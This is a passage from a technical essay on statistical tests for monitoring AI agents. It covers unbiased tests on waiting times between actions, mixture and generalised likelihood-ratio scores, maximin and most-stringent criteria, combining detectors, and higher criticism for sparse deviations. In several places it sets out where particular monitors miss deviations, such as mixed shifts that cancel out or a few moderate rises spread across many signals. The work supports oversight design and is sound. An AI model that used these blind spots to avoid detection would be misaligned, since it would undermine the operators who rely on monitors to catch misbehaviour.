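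Among tests that meet both conditions, the same one is most powerful against every $\theta$. For any given $\theta$, an extension of the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the most powerful such test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a straight line $a + bT$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen to satisfy the conditions. The likelihood ratio is an exponential curve in $T$, so if it crosses the line twice, it lies below the line only between the crossings. The best test therefore raises an alarm when $T$ falls outside an interval, and the ends of that interval depend only on the two conditions, not on $\theta$.

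For continuous signals, Bar-Lev and Hoessly (2026) prove in *Exact two-sided p-values in natural exponential families* that exactly one pair of cutoffs satisfies both conditions at each $\alpha$, and that the alarm region at a smaller $\alpha$ lies inside the region at a larger one. The operator can therefore replace the two cutoffs with one score and one threshold.

### Waiting times between actions

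Suppose the signal is the waiting time between two of an agent's actions, and that under the baseline it has an exponential distribution with rate 1. The unit of time is then the agent's normal average wait, which might be ten seconds. An agent that rushes has a rate above 1 and an agent that stalls has a rate below 1. Let $\alpha = 0.05$. A test that flags waits below $c_1$ and above $c_2$ has power

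$$\beta(\lambda) = 1 - e^{-\lambda c_1} + e^{-\lambda c_2}$$

against an agent working at rate $\lambda$.

The equal-tailed test, which most people would use, can be less likely to flag an agent that has sped up than one working at its normal rate. It gives each tail half of the allowed false-alarm probability, so it flags waits below 0.0253 or above 3.689 times the normal average. If the average is ten seconds, those limits are about a quarter of a second and 37 seconds. When an agent works at 1.5 times its normal rate, the probability of a very short wait rises from 0.025 to 0.037, but the probability of a very long one falls from 0.025 to 0.004. The test therefore flags this agent with probability 0.041, compared with 0.05 for a normal one. The probability stays below 0.05 at every rate between one and two times normal.

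For the unbiased test, setting $\beta'(1) = 0$ gives

$$c_1 e^{-c_1} = c_2 e^{-c_2},$$

and together with the false-alarm rate this yields $c_1 \approx 0.042$ and $c_2 \approx 4.77$. The lower tail now receives 4.15 of the 5 per cent and the upper tail only 0.85. Whelan (2016), in *Optimal Tests of Hypotheses*, derives the corresponding equation for gamma distributions, of which the exponential is a special case, and shows that it also describes the likelihood-ratio test that uses the best-fitting rate as the alternative. That test supplies a single score, $x - 1 - \ln x$ for a wait of $x$, which is large for both very short and very long waits. Its threshold is 2.20.

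The last column of this table shows the highest power any test could have against each rate if the operator knew in advance whether the agent would rush or stall. For a rushing agent, the test with this power flags waits below $-\ln(1-\alpha) = 0.051$ (Jordan and Sun, 2014, *More on Hypothesis Testing, Local Power, and Unbiased Test*).

| Agent's rate | Equal-tailed test | Unbiased test | Best test for that direction |
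|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.694 | 0.625 | 0.741 |
| 0.25 | 0.404 | 0.314 | 0.473 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.113 | 0.224 |
| 1 (normal) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1.5 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.226 |
| 10 | 0.224 | 0.345 | 0.401 |

The unbiased test does better than the equal-tailed test against every rushing agent and worse against every stalling one shown. At half the normal rate, it catches 11 per cent of cases, while the equal-tailed test catches 17 per cent. It is still the best unbiased test, because the equal-tailed test is biased. An operator who mainly worries about stalled agents would be right to prefer the equal-tailed test.

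An operator can detect the bias from a log of false alarms, without examples of misbehaviour. Under the unbiased test, the flagged normal waits average 1, the same as all normal waits, while under the equal-tailed test they average 2.35. The operator can also set the cutoffs without a formula for the baseline, by adjusting them on logged normal runs until both conditions hold. The resulting test is optimal only against deviations that reweight the baseline by $e^{\theta x}$, and a real agent's misbehaviour may not take that form.

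A popular anomaly detection method, which flags the values least probable under the baseline, does much worse. The exponential density is highest at zero and decreases from there, so this method flags only waits above 3.00. It catches an agent working at rate 1.5 about 1 per cent of the time, and an agent working at rate 10 practically never. If the operator instead records the logarithm of the wait, the density becomes proportional to $x e^{-x}$, and the same method becomes exactly the unbiased test. Because the result depends on how the wait is recorded, even when the agent and the baseline are unchanged, "least probable" is a poor definition of "most suspicious" for a continuous signal.

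These bias problems all come from skewness. Bar-Lev and Hoessly prove that the equal-tailed test is the best unbiased test at every $\alpha$ only if the baseline is symmetric about its mean. For a chi-square baseline less skewed than the exponential, *On two-sided p-values for non-symmetric distributions* (2008) gives an unbiased split of 3.7 and 1.3 per cent between the tails. If the monitor adds up 20 independent waits, the split is about 2.9 and 2.1 per cent. The equal-tailed test is then biased only for rates between 1 and about 1.03, and its power never falls below 4.9 per cent. Whelan's example has the same distribution as this total, and he has to magnify the plot around the baseline to make the dip in power visible. Adding up waits also helps far more than moving the cutoffs. Against rate 1.5, the unbiased test has a power of about 0.41 on the total, compared with 0.06 on a single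 wait.

### Treating some deviations as equivalent

Invariance is another way to narrow the choice of tests. The operator specifies transformations of the signals that make no difference to the problem, and accepts only tests that give the same result before and after them. With one standardised normal signal, the operator might treat a rise and a fall of equal size as equivalent. The test must then depend only on the absolute value of the signal, which again leads to the two-sided test. In *On UMPS hypothesis testing*, Paindaveine (2023) proposes a related restriction for symmetric baselines, requiring the power function to be symmetric, partly because the classical theory constructs best unbiased tests only in exponential models.

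With ten independent normal signals, rotating the readings leaves the baseline distribution unchanged, so one could require a test to be invariant, meaning that it gives the same result after any rotation. A rotation can carry a run's ten readings to any other ten with the same sum of squares, so an invariant test can depend only on that sum. The distribution of the sum depends only on the length of the shift and has a monotone likelihood ratio in that length. By the Karlin–Rubin theorem, flagging large sums of squares is uniformly most powerful among the invariant tests.

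The optimality proof is sound, but the baseline alone does not justify the symmetry. A rotation can turn a jump in outgoing requests into a slight rise in all ten signals, but an operator may have good reasons to expect or fear one more than the other. In Whelan's two-signal example, the best score is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ if the operator gives equal weight to all pairs of shifts. If the operator gives more weight to pairs in which both signals shift, in proportion to $(\theta_1\theta_2)^2$, the score gains a factor of $(1+x_1^2)(1+x_2^2)$. That factor is 10 for readings of 3 and 0 but about 30 for two readings of 2.12, although both runs have the same sum of squares.

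A weaker symmetry assumption would treat the signals as interchangeable and ignore their signs. This is easier to defend because it only means that the operator doesn't know which signal will change or in which direction. But it doesn't determine which test to use, since the largest absolute signal and the sum of squares both satisfy it. The first is better at detecting a deviation concentrated in a few signals, and the second at detecting one spread across many.

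### How little unbiasedness guarantees

The largest absolute signal, the sum of squares and the absolute sum are unbiased against any change in the averages of the ten signals. The region each test counts as normal (a cube, a ball and a slab, respectively) is convex and symmetric about the centre. T. W. Anderson proved in 1955 that shifting a Gaussian distribution away from the centre of such a region never makes it more likely to land inside. The absolute sum is therefore unbiased even though it flags the mixed deviation, in which five signals rise and five fall, exactly as often as it flags normal runs.

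A monitor that ignored the agent and raised an alarm at random in 1% of runs would also be unbiased. McCormack (2025), in *On the Existence of Unbiased Hypothesis Tests*, calls such tests trivial and sets them aside. He also defines a strictly unbiased test as one whose power against every deviation exceeds its false-alarm rate. The absolute sum does not meet this definition, but a test with a power of only 0.0101 against every deviation would meet it at $\alpha = 0.01$.

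With several signals, there is generally no best unbiased test either. A two-sided test on the tool-call rate alone is unbiased, and no unbiased test is better at detecting a change confined to that rate. A two-sided test on the sum is likewise unbiased, and no unbiased test is better at detecting the diffuse deviation. At $\alpha = 0.01$, each test detects the deviation it is best suited to with probability 0.92 when that deviation has length 4, but the two tests flag different runs.

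An operator can recover a best test by testing a single parameter and treating the others as nuisance parameters. *Uniformly most powerful unbiased test for conditional independence in Gaussian graphical model* (2016) sets out the method, which chooses the cutoffs for one statistic from its distribution given the observed values of all the others. This suits an operator who wants to know whether one particular parameter has changed while the rest vary freely. It is less suitable for unknown misbehaviour, because it treats changes in every other parameter as normal. McCormack shows that for some hypotheses about categorical data, the resulting test has no power at any sample size.

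Whether a best unbiased test exists can depend on the false-alarm rate. In McCormack's example, a run has three possible outcomes, each with probability 1/3 under the baseline. Under either of two deviations, the first outcome has probability 3/4. The remaining 1/4 goes to the second outcome under one deviation and to the third under the other. Up to $\alpha = 1/3$, a best unbiased test exists and uses all of its allowed false alarms on the first outcome. Above 1/3, the operator must also choose between flagging the second outcome and the third, so no unbiased test is best against both deviations.

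The requirement can also rule out every useful test. Suppose a run ends in one of $k$ outcomes, all of which occur in normal operation, and a deviation may change their probabilities in any way. If the monitor judges one run at a time, every test whose chance of raising an alarm depends on the outcome is biased, because an agent that always ended in the outcome least likely to raise an alarm would trigger fewer alarms than a normal agent. This follows from McCormack's theorem that the smallest sample for a nontrivial unbiased test equals the lowest degree of a polynomial that separates normal behaviour from the deviations. When every deviation is allowed, no polynomial of degree one separates them, but the sum of squared differences from the baseline probabilities does and has degree two, so two runs are enough. For instance, if all outcomes are equally common in normal operation, the monitor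 can flag pairs of runs that end in the same outcome, because any change in the probabilities makes such pairs more frequent.

### A dispute over biased tests

Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor's New Tests*, argued that statisticians had come to recommend bad tests because they wanted unbiased ones. They reviewed five problems in which the null hypothesis is composite and the likelihood-ratio test is biased, and they defended that test in each. Other statisticians had enlarged its alarm region without raising the worst-case false-alarm rate, which made the test less biased and more powerful everywhere.

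One of their problems applies easily to agents. Suppose that normal work can involve many reads of confidential files or many uploads, but not an increase in both. The likelihood-ratio test at $\alpha = 0.05$ raises an alarm when both standardised signals exceed 1.645. It flags almost 5 per cent of normal runs if one signal is very high and the other has its usual average, but only 0.25 per cent if both have their usual averages. If both averages rise by half a standard deviation, it flags 1.6 per cent of runs. The test is biased because this is less than the 5 per cent for the worst normal case.

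Roger Berger's 1989 tests reduce this bias by adding further alarm regions. They flag some runs in which both signals are arbitrarily close to their normal averages, and one version, which Berger himself called counterintuitive, even flags runs in which both are below average. Perlman and Wu objected that such readings cannot be strong evidence of a rise in both signals. They also noted that the only unbiased tests for this problem are trivial, so an operator who insisted on one would be left with random alarms.

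Another example is testing whether an average lies between $-1$ and $1$ when its variance is unknown. An operator might do this to certify that an updated agent still works at its usual rate. In 1997, Brown, Hwang and Munk built an unbiased test for this problem that data can pass however noisy they are. They conceded that it could place a statistician in an "embarrassing position" and suggested truncated versions. Berger and Hsu had defended the general approach a year earlier, writing that "notions of size, power, and unbiasedness are more fundamental than 'intuition'". Perlman and Wu thought this attitude endangered the credibility of statistics.

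Their position has limits, some of which they acknowledge. They describe a problem, due to Charles Stein, with three outcomes whose baseline probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Under the two possible deviations, the probabilities become 0.60, 0.40 and 0, or 0.60, 0 and 0.40. At $\alpha = 0.50$, the likelihood-ratio test flags the last two outcomes and catches either deviation only 40 per cent of the time, whereas flagging the first outcome would catch either one 60 per cent of the time. The baseline is fixed in this problem, and the test's bias is plainly a defect. Perlman and Wu (2003), in *On the validity of the likelihood ratio and maximum likelihood methods*, identified a further class of problems in which the likelihood-ratio test is inappropriate. Statisticians have also continued to replace conservative tests of composite hypotheses. *Optimal Tests of the Composite Null Hypothesis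 Arising in Mediation Analysis* (2021) criticises existing tests of whether one variable affects another through a third as underpowered, and develops more powerful ones that keep the false-positive rate under control.

Perlman and Wu judge a test by whether each result is sound evidence, as R. A. Fisher did. Fisher thought the Neyman–Pearson approach suited industrial quality control but was irrelevant to science. Monitoring thousands of runs is much closer to quality control, so long-run error rates matter more to a monitor's operator than to the scientists Perlman and Wu had in mind. But their conclusion about the file-and-upload monitor also holds when judged by long-run error rates. If most normal runs have both signals near their usual averages, raising the false-alarm rate for those runs from 0.25 per cent towards 5 per cent could produce up to twenty times as many alarms, and reviewers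 would find nothing unusual in the extra runs.

### When to ask for an unbiased test

An unbiased test is most useful when a single signal can move either way from one well-measured, skewed baseline and the operator has no reason to favour either direction. Waiting times, token counts and run lengths are good candidates. An equal-tailed test on such a signal may miss moderate changes in one direction, and adjusting the cutoffs to make the test unbiased does not raise the false alarm rate.

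The operator should first decide which changes are too small to matter. If it does not matter when an agent works at less than twice its normal rate, the equal-tailed test on waiting times is already unbiased against agents that rush enough to matter, and it is more sensitive to stalling than the unbiased test. If one direction is much more harmful or likely than the other, it makes more sense to allot more of the allowed false alarms to that direction and accept some bias. Bar-Lev and Hoessly compared four tests on a skewed distribution with an average of 1. When the average fell to 0, the unbiased test had a power of 0.15 and the test that flags the least probable values had 0.08. When the average rose to about 3, the figures were 0.19 and 0.27. Both tests flagged 5 per cent of normal observations, but almost half of those flagged by one were not flagged by the other.

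When a monitor uses many signals, the operator can rule it out for being biased, but unbiasedness rarely helps to choose among the monitors that remain. The operator should not require unbiasedness at all when agents do several kinds of normal work, because the requirement means comparing every deviation with the normal runs that are hardest to tell apart from misbehaviour.

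## Weighing the possible deviations in one score

Requiring an unbiased test rules out some bad monitors, but an operator with ten signals still has many tests to choose from. Each test has a separate power for every deviation, so the operator must combine those powers into a single number to rank the tests. That number could be the average power, the lowest power, or the largest gap between a test's power and the best attainable. Any of these leads to one score, and the false-alarm rate then fixes the threshold. Each also involves a judgement about which misses matter most, which is easy to overlook in the formula.

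### Averaging the power over a list

Suppose the operator lists some deviations $d_1, \dots, d_m$ and gives them weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ that add up to 1. The average power of a test is

$$\sum_{j} w_j\, P_{d_j}(\text{alarm}).$$

This sum is itself a probability. It is the chance of an alarm if someone first picks a deviation at random according to the weights and then draws a run from it. Such a run has the density $\sum_j w_j p_j(x)$, called a mixture, which is fully specified. The Neyman–Pearson lemma therefore applies, and the test with the highest average power raises an alarm when

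$$L_w(x) = \sum_j w_j\, \frac{p_j(x)}{p_0(x)} \ge k.$$

The score is simply the weighted average of the likelihood ratios for the separate deviations.

For example, suppose that one of the ten signals rises by 4 and that the operator has no idea which. With equal weights, the score is

$$L_w(x) = \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} e^{4x_i - 8}.$$

A reading of 4 adds 2,981 to the sum, a reading of 3 adds 55, and a reading of 2 adds 1. The largest signal therefore dominates the score, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ the power is about 0.82, much the same as for a threshold on the largest signal alone. Lehmann and Romano show in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* that no other test has a higher minimum power over these ten deviations.

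The score can be quick to compute even when the list of possible deviations is long. If each of ten signals shifts by 1.265, either up or down, there are 1,024 possible deviations. With equal weights, the logarithm of the mixture score is $\sum_i \ln\cosh(1.265\,x_i) - 8$, which requires only ten evaluations of $\ln\cosh$. This behaves like the sum of squares for small readings but grows only in proportion to large ones, so a single extreme reading has less influence than it would in a sum of squares.

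The operator can set $k$ from normal runs, as for any other score. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximate Least-Favorable Distributions and Nearly Optimal Tests via Stochastic Mirror Descent* that the cutoff for a likelihood ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$. The ratio averages 1 over normal runs, so by Markov's inequality at most a fraction $1/k$ of them can reach $k$. A threshold of 100 therefore guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent if the baseline density is right, whatever weights the operator chose. However, the exact threshold in the example is about 8. Using 100 instead would flag only about one normal run in a thousand and reduce the power from 0.82 to 0.61.

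### How much the weights matter

A natural weight for a deviation is its expected frequency multiplied by the harm of missing it, although nobody knows these frequencies. Among tests with the same false-alarm rate, the one with the highest average power under these weights also has the lowest expected harm from missed deviations.

Rough weights are often good enough because they affect the cutoffs only through their logarithms. Suppose a deviation raises one signal by 4. A tenfold error in its weight then shifts the cutoff, the reading at which that deviation's term alone reaches $k$, by $\ln(10)/4$, or 0.58. With $k$ held fixed, this shift changes the power against that deviation by at most 23 percentage points, and by much less if the power is already close to 0 or 1.

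Leaving a deviation off the list can be much worse than weighting it imprecisely. The absolute value of the sum of the ten signals is exactly the mixture score for a list with two equally weighted entries, all signals up and all signals down. That list omits the mixed deviation, in which rises and falls cancel, so this score cannot detect it. An operator with limited time should therefore look for missing kinds of deviation before refining the weights.

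The calculation can also start with a test and find the weights that would justify it. In an earlier example, one test of the tool-call rate flagged readings above 1.751 or below $-2.326$, which put four fifths of the false alarms in the upper tail. If the possible shifts are $+2$ and $-2$, the mixture score is the same at both cutoffs when the rise has a weight of 0.76 and the fall 0.24. The operator who chose those cutoffs was therefore treating a rise as about three times as important as a fall, perhaps without realising it.

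For scores too complicated for algebra, *Numerical Analysis of Test Optimality* (Ketz, McCloskey and Scherer, 2025) gives an algorithm that searches for the weights. It finds the best test for some initial weights, compares its power with that of the existing test at each deviation on the list, and increases the weights where the existing test does better. Repeating this leads either to weights that justify the existing test or to a single test at least as powerful against every deviation on the list. The paper applies the method to two tests from econometrics. One had virtually the same power as an optimal test, while the other fell short by up to 0.3 percentage points. The computation becomes impractical when the deviations have too many parameters, so someone checking a monitor with hundreds of signals could apply it only to simplified cases.

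Under average power, an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth the same as one from 0.8 to 0.9. Song, Dulek and Gezici (2025), in *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework*, instead maximise $\sum_j w_j\, g(\beta_j)$, where $\beta_j$ is the power against deviation $j$ and $g$ can be any smooth increasing function. The best test still compares one weighted likelihood ratio with one threshold, but the weight on deviation $j$ becomes $w_j\, g'(\beta_j)$. These weights depend on the power of the test they define, so the operator has to find the weights and the test together. Song and colleagues do this with a numerical search over the cutoffs.

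Suppose a loop raises the tool-call rate by 2, skipped checks lower it by 4, and $\alpha = 0.05$. With equal weights, the test with the highest average power catches the rise 60 per cent of the time and the fall 95 per cent. If $g$ is the square root, which favours deviations with low power, the figures become 61 and 94 per cent. If we instead use ordinary average power and give the rise nine times the weight of the fall, the figures are 63 and 87 per cent.

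### Using the deviation that fits best

The generalised likelihood ratio does without weights. For each run it uses whichever deviation in the set explains that run best:

$$G(x) = \max_{d}\, \frac{p_d(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The three scores compared earlier on ten signals (the sum of squares, the largest signal and the absolute sum) all come from this formula and differ only in which deviations they allow. If the signals can shift in any combination, the best-fitting shift is the vector of readings itself, and $\ln G = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i^2$. If only one signal can shift, $\ln G$ is half the square of the largest absolute signal. If all ten must shift by the same amount, it is $(\sum_i x_i)^2/20$.

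The method cannot express that some deviations in the set are more plausible than others. An operator might allow every combination of shifts but think that a jump in a single signal is especially likely. Adding single-signal jumps to the set would change nothing, because they are already in it and another combination nearly always fits the readings better. With a mixture, the operator could give those jumps extra weight.

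Generalised likelihood ratios are easy to construct and have some optimality properties in large samples. But as Song and colleagues note, they are not optimal in general for a finite number of observations. They do poorly, for example, in Stein's three-outcome problem, described above. The method can also become unstable when the set of possible deviations is very flexible. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, consider many signals, of which an unknown small fraction shift by an unknown amount. There, the generalised likelihood ratio tends to infinity as the number of signals grows, even when nothing has shifted. Donoho and Jin doubt that it can reliably detect subtle departures.

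### Guaranteeing a minimum power

An operator who distrusts all weights can use the maximin test, which makes the lowest power across the possible deviations as high as possible. It guarantees a minimum detection rate, such as 60 per cent, whichever of those deviations occurs.

No test can guarantee power above $\alpha$ against every deviation when power changes continuously, as it usually does, because a monitor flags deviations barely different from normal behaviour at a rate close to $\alpha$. Lehmann and Romano observe that any unbiased test reaches this limit. Unless the deviations are restricted, the maximin criterion therefore reduces to unbiasedness, which even random alarms satisfy.

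The restriction is a margin, the smallest deviation that the monitor is meant to detect. Lehmann and Romano use the term "indifference zone" for the region between normal behaviour and the margin. The guarantee covers only deviations at least as large as the margin.

The operator can also choose the guaranteed power first and then find the margin it requires. Fromont and Laurent (2006) rate their tests this way in *Adaptive goodness-of-fit tests in a density model*, using the smallest distance from the baseline at which the power is guaranteed to reach a chosen level. For ten signals at $\alpha = 0.01$, the sum of squares guarantees a power of 0.58 against shifts of length 4. Raising the guarantee to 0.80 requires a margin of about 4.7. An operator who knew the direction of the shift could achieve the same power with a margin of 3.2.

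The best test depends on how the operator measures the size of a deviation. If size means the length of the shift, the maximin test uses the sum of squares. If only rises matter and size means the total rise across all signals, Lehmann and Romano show that the maximin test uses the plain sum. With a margin of 12.65 on the total, the sum catches any deviation beyond the margin at least 95 per cent of the time. But the concentrated deviation, a rise of 4 in one signal, has a total of only 4, so it falls in the indifference zone and the sum usually misses it, even though it is as large as the diffuse deviation when measured by length.

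Neither measure shows how much harm a deviation does. A loop that adds 20 tool calls a minute may be a shift of 4 standardised units and cost a little money, while one unauthorised upload may hardly move any signal. A margin set in these units can therefore exclude the deviations that the operator most wants to catch. If it excludes uploads, the operator can add a signal that responds to them.

To find a maximin test, one looks for the weights that make the operator's problem hardest. Suppose a test has the highest average power for some weights $w$, and that its average power under those weights equals its lowest power over all deviations beyond the margin. Then for any rival test with the same false-alarm rate,

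$$\text{lowest power of rival} \le \text{average power of rival} \le \text{average power of test} = \text{lowest power of test}.$$

The first inequality holds because an average is never below the minimum, and the second because the test is best for those weights. No rival can therefore have a higher lowest power. Lehmann and Romano call such weights least favourable, since any other weights would allow an average power at least as high. On a finite list, an operator can look for them by repeatedly moving weight towards the deviation with the lowest power and recalculating the test. (Aradillas Fernández and colleagues have an algorithm with proven guarantees for the mirror-image problem, in which there is one deviation and several kinds of normal work.)

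Least favourable weights can look absurd. In the example with a rise of 2 and a fall of 4, they are 99.5 per cent on the rise and 0.5 per cent on the fall. The maximin test flags readings above 1.65 or below $-3.65$, and catches each deviation 64 per cent of the time. The fall would be easy to catch, but the test gives up most of that advantage to catch the rise slightly more often. If the operator accepted catching the rise 62 per cent of the time, the test would catch the fall 92 per cent of the time.

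The last option is an instance of what Song and colleagues call the restricted Neyman–Pearson approach, which maximises average power while keeping the lowest power at or above a set floor. This seems a better way to express caution than a pure maximin rule, under which any gain in power against the hardest deviation, however small, justifies any loss elsewhere that doesn't lower the minimum.

### Limiting the shortfall

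A test's power $\beta(d)$ against a deviation $d$ can be low because the test is badly suited to $d$ or because no test could detect $d$ well. To separate the two cases, let $\beta^*(d)$ be the highest power against $d$ of any test with the same false-alarm rate. The shortfall $\beta^*(d) - \beta(d)$ is the power that the operator loses by not knowing the deviation in advance, so *Locally Regular and Efficient Tests in Non-Regular Semiparametric Models* (2024) calls it the regret of the test. The most stringent test minimises the largest regret across the possible deviations.

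The table compares the criteria on the tool-call rate at $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Criterion | Alarm above | Alarm below | Power, rise of 2 | Power, fall of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, equal weights | 1.74 | −2.37 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Highest average, rise weighted 9 to 1 | 1.66 | −2.88 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Highest average, with a floor of 0.62 | 1.69 | −2.58 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Highest minimum (maximin) | 1.65 | −3.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
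| Smallest largest shortfall (most stringent) | 1.75 | −2.34 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Generalised likelihood ratio, any shift | 1.96 | −1.96 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Best test for that deviation alone | varies | varies | 0.64 | 0.99 |

The most stringent test falls short by 3.9 percentage points against each deviation. Here it is almost the same as the test for equal weights, though the two can differ in other problems. The maximin test falls short by less than 0.1 percentage points against the rise but by 35 against the fall.

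A most stringent test can exist without a margin, because the shortfall vanishes for deviations too small for any test to detect. If the tool-call rate may shift by any amount in either direction, the most stringent test is the ordinary two-sided one with cutoffs at $\pm 1.96$. Its largest shortfall is 12.5 points, at shifts of about 1.8.

With ten signals and no restriction on the direction of the shift, Lehmann and Romano's symmetry argument leads to the sum-of-squares test. At shifts of length 3.2, this test catches about 31 per cent of cases, while an operator who knew the shift would catch 80 per cent. This 49-point shortfall is the test's largest, and no other test can guarantee a smaller one over all directions and lengths. The test is therefore called "most stringent", although it can lose more than half of the attainable power.

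The criterion also gives little weight to deviations that every test detects poorly. If the best attainable power against some serious deviation is 0.10, the shortfall can't be more than 0.10, so the chosen test may have almost no power against that deviation in exchange for a slightly smaller shortfall against others. An operator who cares about such a deviation should give it explicit weight or find a signal that makes it easier to detect.

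A large shortfall also doesn't prove that a monitor is badly designed. Ketz and colleagues stress that the benchmark $\beta^*$ comes from a different test for each deviation, so a single test generally cannot reach it for all of them. Their algorithm is designed to make a fairer comparison by checking whether some other single test does at least as well against every deviation on the list.

### Combining separate detectors

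Mixtures and generalised likelihood ratios both need a density for each deviation. Many operators will instead have only a few detectors, perhaps one for loops, one for unusual network traffic and a probe. The detectors' scores have different units, but the operator can put them on a common scale by converting each to a p-value, the probability that a normal run scores at least as high.

The smallest p-value can then serve as the combined score, with small values being suspicious. Its threshold has to be stricter than $\alpha$ because each detector adds false alarms of its own. Lehmann and Romano calculate that ten independent tests at 5 per cent produce at least one false alarm 40 per cent of the time, and fifty tests do so 92 per cent of the time. If detector $i$ receives a share $s_i$ of the false-alarm budget and the shares add up to 1, the combined rule is to raise an alarm when

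$$\min_i \frac{p_i}{s_i} \le \alpha.$$

Detector $i$ then causes false alarms at a rate of at most $s_i \alpha$, so the combined rate is at most $\alpha$, however strongly the detectors are correlated. This method, the Bonferroni procedure, wastes part of the budget when detectors overlap. For example, two copies of the same detector, each with half the budget, would flag only $\alpha/2$ of normal runs. The operator can use the rest by running all the detectors on the same normal runs and relaxing the common threshold until the combined false-alarm rate reaches $\alpha$.

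In the ten-signal example at $\alpha = 0.01$, the operator might combine the largest absolute signal with the absolute sum. The powers in this table are lower bounds in the rows where both detectors have a budget, because a run that one detector misses may still set off the other.

| Budget for largest signal | Budget for absolute sum | Power, concentrated | Power, diffuse | Power, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
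| 0.010 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

With an equal split of the false-alarm budget, the combination catches at least 70 per cent of concentrated deviations and 88 per cent of diffuse ones, compared with 76 and 92 per cent for the detector specialised in each type. Giving the absolute sum only a tenth of the budget raises detection of the diffuse deviation from 20 to 76 per cent and lowers detection of the concentrated one by about one percentage point. Normal distributions have thin tails, so even a tenfold cut in a detector's false alarms raises its cutoff only moderately.

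The combination still does badly against the mixed deviation, because neither detector is suited to it. Adding the sum of squares as a third detector and splitting the budget equally among the three gives a power of at least 0.66 against the concentrated deviation, 0.86 against the diffuse one and 0.45 against the mixed one. For many operators, this is probably more useful than any refinement of the first two detectors.

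Fromont and Laurent studied the same construction for a harder problem, testing whether a sample came from a stated density. They combined tests for departures at many levels of detail and ran them all at the same significance level, using simulations from the baseline to set it so that the combined false-alarm rate is $\alpha$. For the collections they chose, the combination performs almost as well as the best single test, with cutoffs that are higher by only a logarithmic factor. They also cite Yuri Ingster's proof that a test must lose some efficiency to adapt to unknown smoothness (roughly, how finely the departure varies).

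Each detector's share of the false alarms acts as a weight. A larger share means the operator considers that detector's deviations more important. Equal shares are also a choice of weights. If three of five detectors look for loops, equal shares allot 60 per cent of the false alarms to loops.

### What breadth costs

Each extra kind of deviation that a monitor looks for gives normal runs another chance to look suspicious. Suppose each direction has one standardised signal, the signals are independent, and the monitor flags the largest absolute value at $\alpha = 0.01$. The last column of the table then gives the shift needed to keep the power at 0.76.

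| Directions searched | Cutoff | Power against a shift of 4 | Shift caught with probability 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 0.92 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 3.29 | 0.76 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 4.42 | 0.34 | 5.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.73 | 0.04 | 6.44 |

How much checking more directions weakens detection depends on the size of the deviation. Going from ten directions to a million increases the shift needed for detection by only about 60 per cent, since the cutoff grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for $n$ directions. A large deviation remains easy to find, but for a deviation of size 4, the same change turns a useful monitor into one that misses 96 per cent of cases.

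Monitoring more signals raises the cutoff more steeply when the signals have longer tails. If baseline waiting times are exponentially distributed, the cutoff for the longest wait rises from 6.9 times the average with ten signals to 18.4 times with a million.

Counting detectors can also overstate how much the threshold must rise, because the increase depends on how different the detectors are. A monitor with only ten signals can search every direction at once by using the sum of their squares. This is equivalent to a cutoff of 4.82 on the length of the vector of readings, well below the 5.73 needed for a million independent directions. A thousand detectors that measure slightly different versions of the tool-call rate likewise need a much smaller increase than a thousand unrelated ones, provided the operator calibrates them jointly on normal runs.

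Checking for more kinds of deviation also requires more data. With 10,000 normal runs, an operator cannot estimate probabilities much below one in 10,000. If a hundred detectors split a total false-alarm rate of 0.01 equally, each has a rate of one in 10,000, which is already at that limit.

### Weak signs in many places

The largest signal and the sum of all signals are both poor scores for a deviation that slightly changes a few dozen signals out of thousands. None of the changed signals may stand out, and the sum dilutes them among all the others. Higher criticism is a score for this situation, and it compares the number of significant signals with the number expected by chance. John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, when 12.5 would be expected by chance alone.

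Donoho and Jin extended Tukey's comparison from one significance level to many. Sort the p-values of the $n$ signals from smallest to largest, and write $p_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th. The score is

$$HC = \max_{i \le \alpha_0 n}\; \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(i/n - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1 - p_{(i)}\right)}},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the highest level to search, for example a half. At each level, the formula compares the share of signals that are significant with the share expected under the baseline, and divides the difference by its standard deviation.

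For a monitor that checks 1,000 signals only for rises, the cutoff for the largest signal is 4.26 at $\alpha = 0.01$. A run in which eight signals exceed 3 but none exceeds 4.26 raises no alarm, even though a normal run has on average 1.35 signals above 3 and only about one in 12,000 has eight or more. Higher criticism would give this run a score of at least 5.7 standard deviations.

Ingster, and then Jin independently, determined when such deviations are detectable at all, in the limit of many signals. If 40 of 10,000 signals rise by the same amount, the likelihood-ratio test requires a rise of about 1.36 standard deviations by Ingster's formula. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism can detect the same rises without using their number or size. A test based only on the largest signal requires a rise of about 1.58 standard deviations. It matches higher criticism only when the deviation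 affects fewer signals than about the fourth root of the total, which is ten here.

Donoho and Jin also report that when the rises are small, the most informative readings are those near $2\mu$, rather than those near the new average $\mu$. Few readings are that high, but a much larger share of them comes from shifted signals.

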